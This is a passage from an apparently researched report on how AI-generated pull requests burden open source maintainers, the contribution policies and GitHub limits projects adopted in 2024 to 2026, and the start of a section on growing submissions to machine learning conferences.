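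Some of the estimates are also inconsistent with each other. The merged share fell by 1.1% overall, but by 3.5% and 18.2% in the two groups that together include every contributor. The overall share could fall by less than both groups' shares only if the group with the higher merge rate came to make up more of the total, but the two groups grew at almost the same pace. The mismatch most likely arose because the team fitted each forecast separately. Combining the two groups would give an overall decline of nearly 4%. The 18.2% drop among one-time contributors is the most reliable of the merge results because it is much larger than this discrepancy.

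### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) counted pull requests that maintainers themselves had marked as slop. Some maintainers rename a bad pull request or label it, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title, or similar words in a label. They found 1,959 matches. One researcher read them all and removed 173 false matches, such as those from projects where "slop" had another meaning, which left 1,786.

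The earliest AI-written pull request in the data dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were no more than five a month. Contributors opened 13 in September 2025 and 50 in October. After a lull at the end of the year, the number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. It was 327 in June and 335 in July, the last month in the data.

These pull requests went to 76 repositories, half of which received fewer than five each. Two repositories received 745, or 42% of the total. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, received 454, and click, a toolkit for writing command-line programs in Python, received 291. The pull requests were spread far more evenly among the 1,074 senders, most of whom sent only one, although one sent 52.

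Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests. Another 27 were still open, and the other 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of them within about six and a half hours. Most were small, with a median of two changed files and 37 changed lines. Raskin and colleagues compare them with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, about 85% of which were merged. The median there was also two changed files, so size alone would rarely identify a slop pull request.

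Only 13.9% of senders disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Two thirds linked their change to an issue, so many had at least started from a problem someone had written down.

The researchers also sorted the reasons that maintainers gave, of which a single pull request could have several:

- For 439 pull requests, about a quarter, maintainers gave no reason. (The paper's summary says "most", which doesn't match its own count.) The two large repositories accounted for 339 of these.
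- In 141 cases the sender had broken the project's policy on AI.
- In 122 cases the changes made no sense to the maintainer, and in 92 they seemed pointless.
- In 117 cases the maintainer said only that the work looked AI-generated.
- In 88 cases the sender had ignored the general rules for contributors, and in 82 the sender's profile aroused suspicion.
- In 76 cases another open pull request already contained the same change.

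Wrong code was a less common problem. Maintainers described 64 of the pull requests as incorrect fixes, and 42 failed to build. Automated tests can catch many of these errors, but judging whether a change is worth having takes someone who knows the project.

The figure of 1,786 is a lower bound on the number of pull requests that maintainers in these repositories regarded as slop. The data leave out those that maintainers closed with a polite note or without a comment or label, described only as "spam" or "low effort", or deleted. Seven pull requests in the sample disappeared between the search and the closer reading, and nobody knows how many had disappeared before the search. The team could not estimate what share of the total its search terms caught.

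The trend is less certain than the level. "Slop" only recently became a common word for this material, and Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. If maintainers in 2026 began to apply the label to pull requests they would have closed silently in 2024, the count would have risen even if the amount of slop had not. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a maintainer may mistake a beginner's clumsy work for a machine's. Only 4.1% of senders protested, which may undercount such mistakes because a discouraged beginner might not bother to protest.

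### Why the two pictures differ

Afroz and colleagues call the problem an "ecosystem-wide structural crisis". Raskin and colleagues think it may be less severe across open source than it feels to the maintainers affected. They disagree partly because they cover different periods. The forecast study ends in December 2025, before the steep rise in flagged pull requests began. If both are right about their own periods, volume rose mildly nearly everywhere in 2025, and the problem became severe in some places in 2026.

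They also count different things. The 27,000 extra pull requests include good ones and AI-assisted work by a project's own staff, but exclude slop that replaced older kinds of bad contribution. The 1,786 include only work that annoyed a maintainer enough to label it. In the last four months of 2025, the forecast study found about 500 extra pull requests a week in 294 repositories, while maintainers of 10,000 repositories flagged 99 in total.

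A rise in the combined total of 294 repositories also doesn't show that most of them saw a rise. Busy projects dominate a sum, as Kibana's numbers illustrate, and Afroz and colleagues don't report how many repositories grew. The concentration in the other study is equally ambiguous. Hugging Face's library may attract an unusual amount of slop because it is famous among people who use AI, or its maintainers may label slop more diligently than others do. To distinguish the two, independent judges would need to rate a sample of unlabelled, rejected pull requests from many projects.

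### From pull requests to hours

Neither team measured how long reviewers worked. The 0.27 days to closure is elapsed time, so a maintainer could have spent the whole six hours on the pull request or only thirty seconds. The median of one comment suggests that most pull requests took little effort to review, but a maintainer might also test a change for an hour and then close it without commenting.

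Most estimates of the time per item are for security reports. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, which looks after a large collection of Ruby software, told LeadDev that reading 20 to 50 reports a week could take a full day, where the weekly review once took perhaps 15 minutes. That is roughly 10 to 24 minutes per report, while Robinson's estimate in Axios was two to eight hours. If an unwanted pull request takes between ten minutes and two hours, the 342 from May 2026 took between 57 and 684 hours in all. The 27,000 extra ones in 2025 would have taken between 4,500 and 54,000 hours, or 15 to 184 hours per repository over the year. A team would hardly notice 15 hours over a year, but 184 hours is more than a month of one person's full-time work.

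The pull requests that maintainers recognise as slop are probably not the ones that take the most time to review, since half of those they rejected were closed within hours. A change that looks reasonable and passes the tests, but turns out after three rounds of questions to rest on a misunderstanding, takes much longer, and the maintainer may never call it slop. The closest measurement of this extra work comes from Zhong and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite in the survey described below. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A round can take a minute or an afternoon, so this doesn't measure hours, but it suggests that each AI-generated pull request takes moderately more time to review, in addition to there being more pull requests.

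### What reviewers report

In October 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open source projects, published a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers that suggests a heavier burden than either count. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, according to the foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. *L'IA générative réduit de moitié le temps de codage open source* notes that 59% of the maintainers surveyed reported more contributions. The software company Red Hat paid for the research, according to Rudra's *Red Hat Funded a Report* (2026).

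If a quarter of all pull requests in the 294 repositories that Afroz and colleagues studied had been slop, those repositories would have received more than 100,000 slop pull requests in 2025 alone. But the 25% figure is an impression that people reported from memory, and it covers different projects and partly different years from the Afroz data. It may also include more than slop, because *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes the category as changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which would include a careful AI-assisted fix.

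Comparing projects of different sizes is more informative, because the same vagueness affects all of them. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers put the share at close to a third. They also reported the fastest growth in submissions and complained most about slow reviews. Their main worry was burnout, whereas maintainers of smaller projects worried most about code quality. Having more contributors doesn't necessarily help a large project handle the extra load, because most of them can't accept changes. Well-known projects also attract more submissions, so the queue can grow much faster than the group that reviews it.

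Contributors in the survey gave a more positive account. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before sending it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. A careless minority may send most of the slop, but Raskin and colleagues found 1,074 people who had sent flagged pull requests, most of them only one, which suggests otherwise. People may also overrate their own care, or check that code works without asking whether the project wants it. Zorz reports that those who use AI also said it cut their time on reviews by more than 40%, although the savings shrank as tasks got harder.

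For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, three quarters of whom had handled at least ten AI-written pull requests. Since these became common, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number they had to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem. The team had gathered almost 3,900 public email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, so only a small minority of the people it could reach responded, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

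If automated tests had passed, 52.3% of respondents were likely to accept a person's refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) without further explanation, but only 19.7% were likely to accept an AI's. For documentation changes, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. The AI version of the question always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues regard the differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

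They explain the reluctance by reviewability debt, the work left to the reviewer when a pull request looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or future ownership is unsettled. Suppose someone sends a generated refactoring with a fluent description and passing tests. The reviewer still has to find out why anyone wanted it, whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters, and who will repair it if it breaks later. A contributor who had thought about these questions could write down the answers in a few minutes, but a reviewer may need an hour to work them out from the code. The debt can be just as large when the code is correct, so counting bad pull requests doesn't measure it.

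*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports separately on how the same 239 people answered questions about trust. For human-written changes, the most common reason to feel sure enough to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour, chosen by 41.0%. Only 23.8% chose tests for AI-written changes, while 55.2% wanted to have reasoned through all the critical cases themselves. When one part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it, 19.4% would block the pull request if a person wrote it and 43.9% if an AI did. Respondents also gave running the code a higher priority, and writing feedback a lower one, when reviewing AI-written changes.

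Running a test suite takes a reviewer almost no effort, while thinking through every critical case takes about the most effort of any check. If reviewers do what they say, AI-written changes should take longer to review. But respondents ranked their activities without timing them, and they did not report using more kinds of check, so Rahman and colleagues say they can't show an increase in total review time. Reviewers may also act differently from what they report. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which the paper cites, 385 developers judged proposed code changes that the researchers had labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions.

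Less formal complaints describe the extra work. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News, two discussion sites popular with programmers. They sorted the posts into 15 themes with the help of an AI model, checked every label and corrected 234. One group of themes, "review friction", covers the work of spotting AI-generated code, the time it takes to review and the loss of trust between colleagues. One poster described a team of six reviewers receiving 30 pull requests a day. Another felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Reviewers also complained of colleagues who passed every comment to a chatbot, as some of curl's reporters did.

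Baltes and colleagues found these discussions by searching for the exact phrase "ai slop" in September 2025, and excluded one thread because it was about using AI successfully. Their material can therefore show what kinds of trouble exist but not how common they are. Much of it also concerns workplaces, where an employer may push programmers to use AI and pays reviewers for their time.

Part of what volunteers lose is the pleasure of teaching. One person on the mentors' mailing list that Afroz and colleagues read said they had enjoyed reviewing beginners' mistakes because these came from a real effort to learn, but that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots". In February 2026, maintainers of Godot, a free video game engine, described severe exhaustion and low morale, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026). Rémi Verschelde,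 one of Godot's leading maintainers, called the pull requests "increasingly draining and demoralizing" in a post that Raskin and colleagues cite.

### Two maintainers, two experiences

Andrew Lamb helps maintain DataFusion, a database engine, and two related projects. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) describes becoming overwhelmed over the previous year by the number and size of pull requests. Many came from newcomers, with long descriptions of the code but little about the problem it was meant to solve. Some people sent more than ten in a day, so the project limited how many each person could have open. When Lamb commented on pull requests, what looked like unedited AI replies often arrived within minutes.

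Regular contributors suffered most. Lamb used to give newcomers priority because the project needed programmers, and time spent teaching one could help it later. Now code arrives faster than anyone can review it, and established members often wait weeks for an answer, though Lamb attributes some of the delay to a habit of starting too many things at once. Larger pieces of work have slowed as well. Lamb therefore plans to look first at pull requests from people who use the software, earlier contributors, people whose work another contributor has already approved, and well-established accounts. Lamb admits this will make it harder for newcomers to build the record that would get them noticed. Counts of rejected pull requests don't include these delays to other people's good work.

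Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows, has had a better experience with AI contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to the project now involve AI. The early AI-written fixes he found in other people's copies of the code addressed symptoms and were fundamentally wrong, but within about a year such fixes were "in the right ballpark". For decades, maintainers had told people who wanted a feature to send a patch, knowing that few could. Now users do send patches, and de Icaza finds even flawed ones useful because they show that somebody met a real problem and give him a starting point for solving it.

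De Icaza is also familiar with contributors who paste review comments into a chatbot, and says that even an occasional encounter can fill a maintainer with rage. But SwiftTerm is a small library, and the people who send patches tend to be programmers who depend on it. Lamb puts such users at the top of the list, because they know which changes are useful and have a reason to keep working until they are right. De Icaza also pays for two AI reviewers and runs both on each patch before reading it closely. The two accounts are compatible because they describe different people using the same tools, and review queues of very different lengths.

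The share of pull requests that involve AI is a poor guide to the share that wastes a reviewer's time. About 80% of SwiftTerm's pull requests involve AI, and the maintainer is grateful for most of them. De Icaza recently offered Godot a small bug fix that already worked in production, one of 60 to 80 improvements that de Icaza's team had made to its own copy of the engine. De Icaza disclosed the use of AI, and Godot turned the fix down under its contribution rules.

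## Rules and limits in open source projects, 2024 to 2026

Godot's maintainers could turn down de Icaza's fix because they had written rules about what they would accept from people who use AI. Few projects had such rules before 2026. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, followed 92 files devoted to AI contributions in popular GitHub repositories, and maintainers created 84 of them in 2026. The rules try to make careless submissions harder to send. They often burden careful contributors too, and a sender who lies may avoid the burden entirely.

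### How common the rules are

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found rules about AI in 118. Their follow-up with Zacchiroli found such rules in 245 of the top 2,000, about one in eight. The team added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281.

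| | 118 policies | 281 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allow AI help with code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Discourage it (first study) or forbid it (second) | 22% | 14.9% |
| Require contributors to disclose it | 51% | 48.8% |
| Require a person to check or understand the work | 74% | 67.3% |

The researchers changed their categories between the two studies, so the second study's higher share of permissive policies doesn't show that projects became more relaxed. In the first study, they counted the social network Mastodon among the projects that discourage AI, although its maintainers only "generally do not encourage" it. The share of policies classed as actively favourable to AI fell from 51% to 7%, which must be mostly because the definitions changed.

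Projects are stricter about AI-written discussion than about AI-generated code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% forbid AI-written comments and discussion, and only 13.9% expressly allow them. Many maintainers are evidently willing to read generated code but don't want to discuss it with a chatbot.

Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against slop in the policies. Nearly half were warnings that maintainers would close bad pull requests with little or no review, another 39 were threats to ban or block people, and 26 were bans on autonomous agents, AI programs that work without supervision. The measures that made headlines were rare. Three policies limited the number of pull requests, three stopped accepting them and three publicly named offenders. The real numbers may be higher, since a project can set a limit on GitHub without writing a rule about it.

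### Bans

The first rules were bans. In spring 2024, two operating system projects, Gentoo and NetBSD, barred AI-generated code, although NetBSD allowed exceptions with written approval. One reason was copyright, because an AI model can reproduce code it was trained on, and a project that accepts that code may breach its licence. RedMonk's *Generative AI policy landscape in open source* (2026), which covers 70 organisations including Gentoo, lists quality and ethics as the other main concerns. Raskin and colleagues note that in 2026 Codeberg, a non-profit code host similar to GitHub, banned AI-generated contributions in its terms of service, which affects many projects at once.

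The programming language Zig has one of the strictest rules, which covers prose as well as code. According to Robles and German, Zig's maintainers see the review of a first contribution as an investment in a future contributor. On that view, reviewing a generated patch is a poor use of their time even when the patch works, because the reviewer's explanations may teach nobody. The maintainers of Immich, a program for storing photos, give the more practical reason that generated code needs "a large amount of back-and-forth".

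A ban saves reviewers time only if they can recognise AI-written code quickly. Contributors can evade it by not disclosing that they used AI, and few of those whose pull requests maintainers flagged as slop had disclosed it. Maintainers then have to judge by how the code looks, and may reject a beginner's own work by mistake. Bans also exclude people who use AI carefully and say so, as de Icaza did. A ban that covers prose also shuts out contributors who rely on AI to translate their messages, a use that Directus, a data-management project, explicitly allows.

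Some demands for bans come from inside a project. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. A member of the project's technical steering committee had generated it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More than 80 developers signed a petition for a project-wide ban on AI-assisted contributions. Rules aimed at outside contributors would not have covered this pull request, because its sender was one of the project's leaders.

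### Disclosure and personal responsibility

About half of all policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure takes a contributor seconds and can help a reviewer decide where to look harder. But projects disagree about what to disclose and how, so someone who follows one project's rules can unintentionally break another's. Apache Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, accepts a line in the change's description that credits the AI tool as co-author. RustPython, a version of the Python language, forbids that line and asks for a different one naming the tool and model. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to delete any such credit and take full ownership of the code.

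Many projects ask for disclosure only when the AI's share was "significant" or "substantial", without defining those terms. Godot's maintainers, by contrast, presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial, and judge larger ones by their complexity, the contributor's experience and the risk to the engine.

Contributors who disclose AI use are at a disadvantage if reviewers trust AI-written changes less, and most of the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed did. Deno, another system for running JavaScript, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests when its maintainers suspect undisclosed use. This gives contributors a reason to disclose, but someone wrongly suspected can't prove they wrote every line by hand. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, don't ask whether contributors used AI and treat it as a normal tool, "similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard".

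A stronger and more common rule requires a person to understand the change and answer for it. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without an AI's help. This moves work from the reviewer to the contributor, who has to find out why the code does what it does before submitting it. Mastodon's policy makes the human contributor solely responsible for the contribution.

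Reviewers can test understanding by asking questions, but a sender can easily pass them to a chatbot, as curl found. Vitest, a testing tool, uses a check that takes less effort. Its maintainers label submissions that seem to come entirely from AI "maybe automated", and these close after three days unless a real person replies. An agent could write the reply, but maintainers no longer have to write a rejection to everyone who sends something and disappears. It is also hard to hold contributors responsible after the merge, when they may be gone. And strictly requiring contributors to understand their changes may turn away a beginner who has found a correct fix but can't yet explain how the rest of the program works.

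Some maintainers address AI agents directly. The contribution guide of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, instructs unsupervised agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. This adds no work for anyone, but it is effective only if the agent reads the file and follows it.

Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich analysed 385 policies to study what happens after projects adopt them. According to Hora and colleagues' summary, adoption brought more disclosure, more engagement by maintainers and richer discussion during review. Rahman and colleagues describe these as associations and add that code quality also differed. More disclosure is to be expected when a project starts asking for it. The richer discussion could mean that contributors explain themselves better, or that maintainers write more comments on each pull request, which would increase the burden that the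 rules are meant to reduce. Projects also tend to write rules when trouble starts, so changes around that time may have other causes. Hugging Face, for example, asks contributors in its policy for the transformers library to keep "review load manageable", and the library received more flagged pull requests than any other repository in the study by Raskin and colleagues.

### Closing the door and vouching

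In February 2026, GitHub described two new settings for maintainers. One allows only collaborators, people the project has given access to, to open pull requests, and the other turns pull requests off for everyone. Until then, GitHub's main tool for handling a sudden influx of unfamiliar users was a temporary limit on which users could take part.

The drawing tool tldraw began closing outsiders' pull requests in January. PocketBase, a small database system, now accepts them only from existing collaborators. Its maintainers call the restriction temporary and blame it on "recent LLM spam". Others who want to fix a problem are asked to open an issue or a discussion and link to their own copy of the code. The maintainers can then look at the proposed fix when they choose, without a pull request awaiting a decision.

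Closing pull requests to outside contributors cuts the queue more reliably than any other rule, and it doesn't require anyone to guess who used AI. But people can post their submissions as issues instead, which still take time to read. The rule also excludes every newcomer, however good, and the project loses fixes that its users would have sent. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall disproportionately on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and says it made the settings optional for this reason.

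Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, lets newcomers participate in a project only after a trusted maintainer endorses them. Newcomers therefore have to make themselves known to the project, and someone inside it has to spend time getting to know them. The Ghostty project also keeps a public list of people who have sent bad AI-generated work. Its maintainers block everyone on the list and invite other projects to use it.

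Someone patient can earn an endorsement with a few good contributions and abuse it later. One Reddit user quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that people were building realistic GitHub profiles to attack software that others depend on. AI makes such a history easier to produce. Honest people without contacts in the project find it harder to get endorsed, and one maintainer's mistake can spread to many other projects through a shared blocklist. The reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues put more weight on newcomers' behavior during the current review, which a list of trusted names can't show, than on their profiles.

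### Caps on open pull requests

On 17 June 2026, GitHub gave maintainers a way to limit how many pull requests one person can have open in a repository. The limit applies to users without write access, which is the right to change the project's code directly. Users who reach the limit can't open another pull request until one of theirs is merged or closed. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list, which gives them no further rights. Draft pull requests, which the contributor has not yet submitted for review, don't count toward the limit.

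GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, and that the limit stays in force until maintainers change it. Since 6 August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their repositories instead of configuring each one separately, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*.

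A cap on each person's open pull requests ties the rate of new submissions to the speed of review. If a project allows k open pull requests per person and takes T weeks on average to decide on one, a contributor can submit at most k/T a week in the long run. With a cap of two and a four-week wait, a contributor can submit one every two weeks. If reviewers fall behind and the wait doubles, the limit drops to one every four weeks. The total queue can't exceed k times the number of contributors.

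A cap on pull requests mainly burdens prolific outsiders, who have to choose which of their changes matter most. Careless contributors can make that choice with little effort, but they can no longer fill the queue by themselves. Under a cap of two, a skilled contributor with five good fixes has to hold three back, perhaps for weeks, unless a maintainer has put them on the bypass list. The cap doesn't affect newcomers with a single fix, so it is much less restrictive than closing pull requests.

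GitHub's cap is also much weaker against many people who each send a few pull requests. The 1,786 flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 people, so a limit of one per person in total would have stopped 712 of them, or 40%. GitHub's cap would have stopped fewer, because it counts only pull requests open at the same time in one repository or organisation. Maintainers closed half of the rejected ones within hours, which freed the sender to open another. A determined sender could also use several accounts. GitHub admits that a cap on one repository does not stop a person from sending pull requests to hundreds of them, and is exploring controls that work across repositories.

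GitHub's evidence for the caps comes from maintainers' statements. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, welcomed it as a way to keep accepting outside work at a pace maintainers could handle. Both comments suggest that caps help with people who send many pull requests at once. GitHub published no before-and-after figures with these comments for waiting times, rejected pull requests or hours of review.

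In October 2026, curl lowered its cap to two open pull requests per contributor. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that the number of pull requests made at least partly with AI had risen steeply over the previous month or so, and that their quality was often disappointing. According to Stenberg, many people sent a "large AI generated word salad" instead of explaining the change themselves, and Stenberg suspected that some of them didn't understand what their agents had produced. The cap applies to everyone, so the team doesn't have to work out who uses AI. Stenberg wanted contributors to get each change right before sending more. Stenberg gave no figures on the effect of the earlier, higher cap.

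### Reviewer time as a commons

In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude argue that all these projects face a tragedy of the commons. The ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised the idea in 1968 with the example of a shared pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' limited time. Each extra submission uses some of it, while the contributor gains a finished change or a better-looking profile.

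CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and many other projects, points out in *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) that careless submissions also hurt every thoughtful contributor waiting in the queue. Lamb's established contributors were in that position.

Hardin's example offers no way for the herders to save the pasture themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had preserved shared resources with rules of their own making, and drew eight design principles from them. Baltes, Cheong and Treude turn these into proposals for software projects, using the example of a contributor who has prepared a bug fix with AI. Under their proposals, the fix would go through the following steps:

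1. The contributor fills in a form stating which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand, and how they tested the result. Everyone has to supply this evidence, since nobody can verify who used AI. A correction to the documentation might need one sentence, while a change to the login code would need tests and a detailed explanation.
2. Software checks the evidence before a reviewer reads it. It runs the contributor's test on the old code, where the test should fail, and on the repaired code, where it should pass. A test that passes on both doesn't detect the bug.
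3. If something is missing, the maintainer returns the fix and asks for it. If the reviewer can't understand part of the change, the contributor has to explain the changed lines, the intended behaviour and how the tests demonstrate it.
4. A contributor who repeatedly breaks the rules may have fewer pull requests open, and in serious cases loses the right to merge code. Anyone who thinks a decision is unfair can ask a designated maintainer to settle it.

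Contributors and reviewers would write these requirements together and revise any that miss defects or take too much time. The project would measure review effort, rework and later bugs before and after introducing them. The project can't address some causes itself, so platforms would have to provide the necessary controls, companies would have to credit employees for reviewing code as well as writing it, and software foundations could collect measurements across projects.

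Running the test on the old code is the most promising of these steps, because it requires no work from the reviewer and a false statement can't pass it. A chatbot can fill in the form as easily as it wrote the fix, and an oral or written explanation also takes up the reviewer's time. The researchers accept this and would reserve explanations mainly for first-time contributors and people whose earlier work had problems.

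The comparison with Ostrom's communities is weaker on boundaries, however. Her first principle requires clear limits on who may use the resource, while Baltes, Cheong and Treude set requirements for what a contribution must include, so that strangers can still take part. That keeps the project open but makes sanctions much less effective. Villagers who share a pasture expect to need it next year, and their neighbours know them. Most senders of flagged pull requests sent only one, and gradually increasing penalties do little to deter someone who won't return. Vouching and closed pull requests are closer to Ostrom's principle, but they also exclude the most newcomers.

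### What maintainers want and whom they may lose

Ostrom's approach takes work, and overloaded maintainers may choose something quicker. To find out whether they do, Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how their projects were responding to AI-generated contributions. They grouped the answers into 11 strategies, estimated the effort each takes, and asked 229 people who work on open source how likely they were to adopt each strategy in their own projects.

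| Strategy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs, without review | Low | 71% |
| Check that contributors understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask about intent or require permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
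| Flag risky submissions by size, account age and similar signs | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's plan before the code | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share triage among more people | High | 34% |

Support averages 69% for low-effort strategies, 62% for medium-effort ones and 41% for high-effort ones. Asking the community to help with triage would increase review capacity directly, but it came last, probably because it needs volunteers with spare time.

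Afroz and colleagues describe this pattern as a "rigidity trap". Maintainers choose defences that take little effort and protect their time now, but make it harder for newcomers to become regular contributors and eventually maintainers. Because that progression takes years, a project can look healthy long after it has stopped recruiting. They compare the contributions to an attack that floods a server, and argue that nobody defends against such an attack by switching the service off.

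Their survey supports the first half of the argument better than the second. Respondents do prefer measures that take little effort. But the most popular one, stricter automated tests, applies equally to newcomers and everyone else, and 67% said they were likely to check contributors' understanding, which takes more effort and might help beginners learn. The 11 strategies in the survey did not include banning AI, capping pull requests or closing them to outsiders, so the answers can't show that maintainers want to shut people out. The answers also describe only what maintainers intend to do, and those who plan to question every contributor may stop if they keep getting replies written by chatbots.

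Closing submissions at the first warning sign is riskier for newcomers. One of the interviewed maintainers said, "If it looks like it is AI-generated, we will just close the PR". Experienced contributors know how to avoid looking like a machine, for example by discussing a change first and keeping it small, but beginners often don't, and rejection can drive people away. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, from before AI coding tools were common, in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had been rejected said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

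A project that excluded all casual contributors would lose little code in the first year. Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote less than 2% of the changes. The project would still lose about half its contributors, including some who would have become maintainers. Nobody can yet say how many, because nearly all the dedicated policies date from 2026. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow newcomers in restricted and open projects for several years and compare how many stay.

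Some projects are trying to keep a way in for beginners without accepting contributions from everyone. Six of the projects studied by Robles and German, including the Firefox browser and LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, reserve simple tasks for newcomers who want to learn. An AI agent can finish such a task in minutes, and mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues complained that people were using AI to take all the easiest ones. Maintainers may not notice if a beginner hands a reserved task to an agent anyway, but honest beginners can at least learn from the rule why the project left the task undone.

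*ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reported on 14 November that ESLint, a widely used tool for finding mistakes in JavaScript code, was ending its payments to contributors. Gooding groups the decision with tighter contribution rules at Rust, Godot and curl. ESLint already required people to disclose AI-generated pull requests and issues. Ending payments reduces the reward for a submission, whereas a cap or a form makes submitting harder. Losing the reward can deter people who contribute mainly for money, but not those who want a better GitHub profile. It falls hardest on skilled contributors who can't afford to work for free.

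## Papers and peer reviews, 2023 to 2026

ESLint could end its payments because it made them itself, but a scientific conference can't take away the jobs, promotions and grants that universities, companies and funding bodies give people for published papers. Papers came to take less work to write, while the reward for getting one accepted stayed just as high.

The best records come from machine learning, the field behind today's AI systems. Its researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are among the largest, and AAAI covers AI more broadly. Several reviewers report on each paper, an area chair weighs their reports and recommends a decision, and the programme chairs run the process.

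### Submissions and reviewers

NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Submissions grew faster at the conferences that followed. ICML's doubled in a year to 24,661 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026), and AAAI's also roughly doubled, to nearly 29,000 (Verma, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, 2026).

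Submissions to ICLR grew by 67% for its 2026 conference, according to the AI training company AI CERTs. They then roughly tripled for 2027, to 60,000, according to an unofficial figure from the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026). Hiemstra also shared a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who said this was more than ICLR had received in all its previous years combined.

| Conference | Submissions | Earlier figure | Reviewers |
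|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 9,467 (2020) | 20,518 |
| AAAI 2026 | Nearly 29,000 | About half as many (2025) | 28,000 (whole committee) |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | About 11,700 (2025) | 18,054 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 12,107 (2025) | 17,886 |
| ICLR 2027 | About 60,000 (unofficial) | 19,525 (2026) | |

Unlike any open source project, these conferences have nearly as many reviewers as submissions. AAAI was able to triple its committee in a single year because a conference can make reviewing a condition of submitting.

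ICLR collected 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, about four per paper and four per reviewer (ICLR, 2026). At the same rates, 60,000 papers would need 240,000 reviews from about 57,000 people.

As a conference grows, it can recruit more people to run peer review more easily than it can find enough expertise. NeurIPS filled many of its area chair positions in 2025 with people who had nominated themselves, and more area chairs than before were new to the role. The programme chairs wrote that growth on this scale makes decisions noisier. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

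### How much of the growth comes from AI

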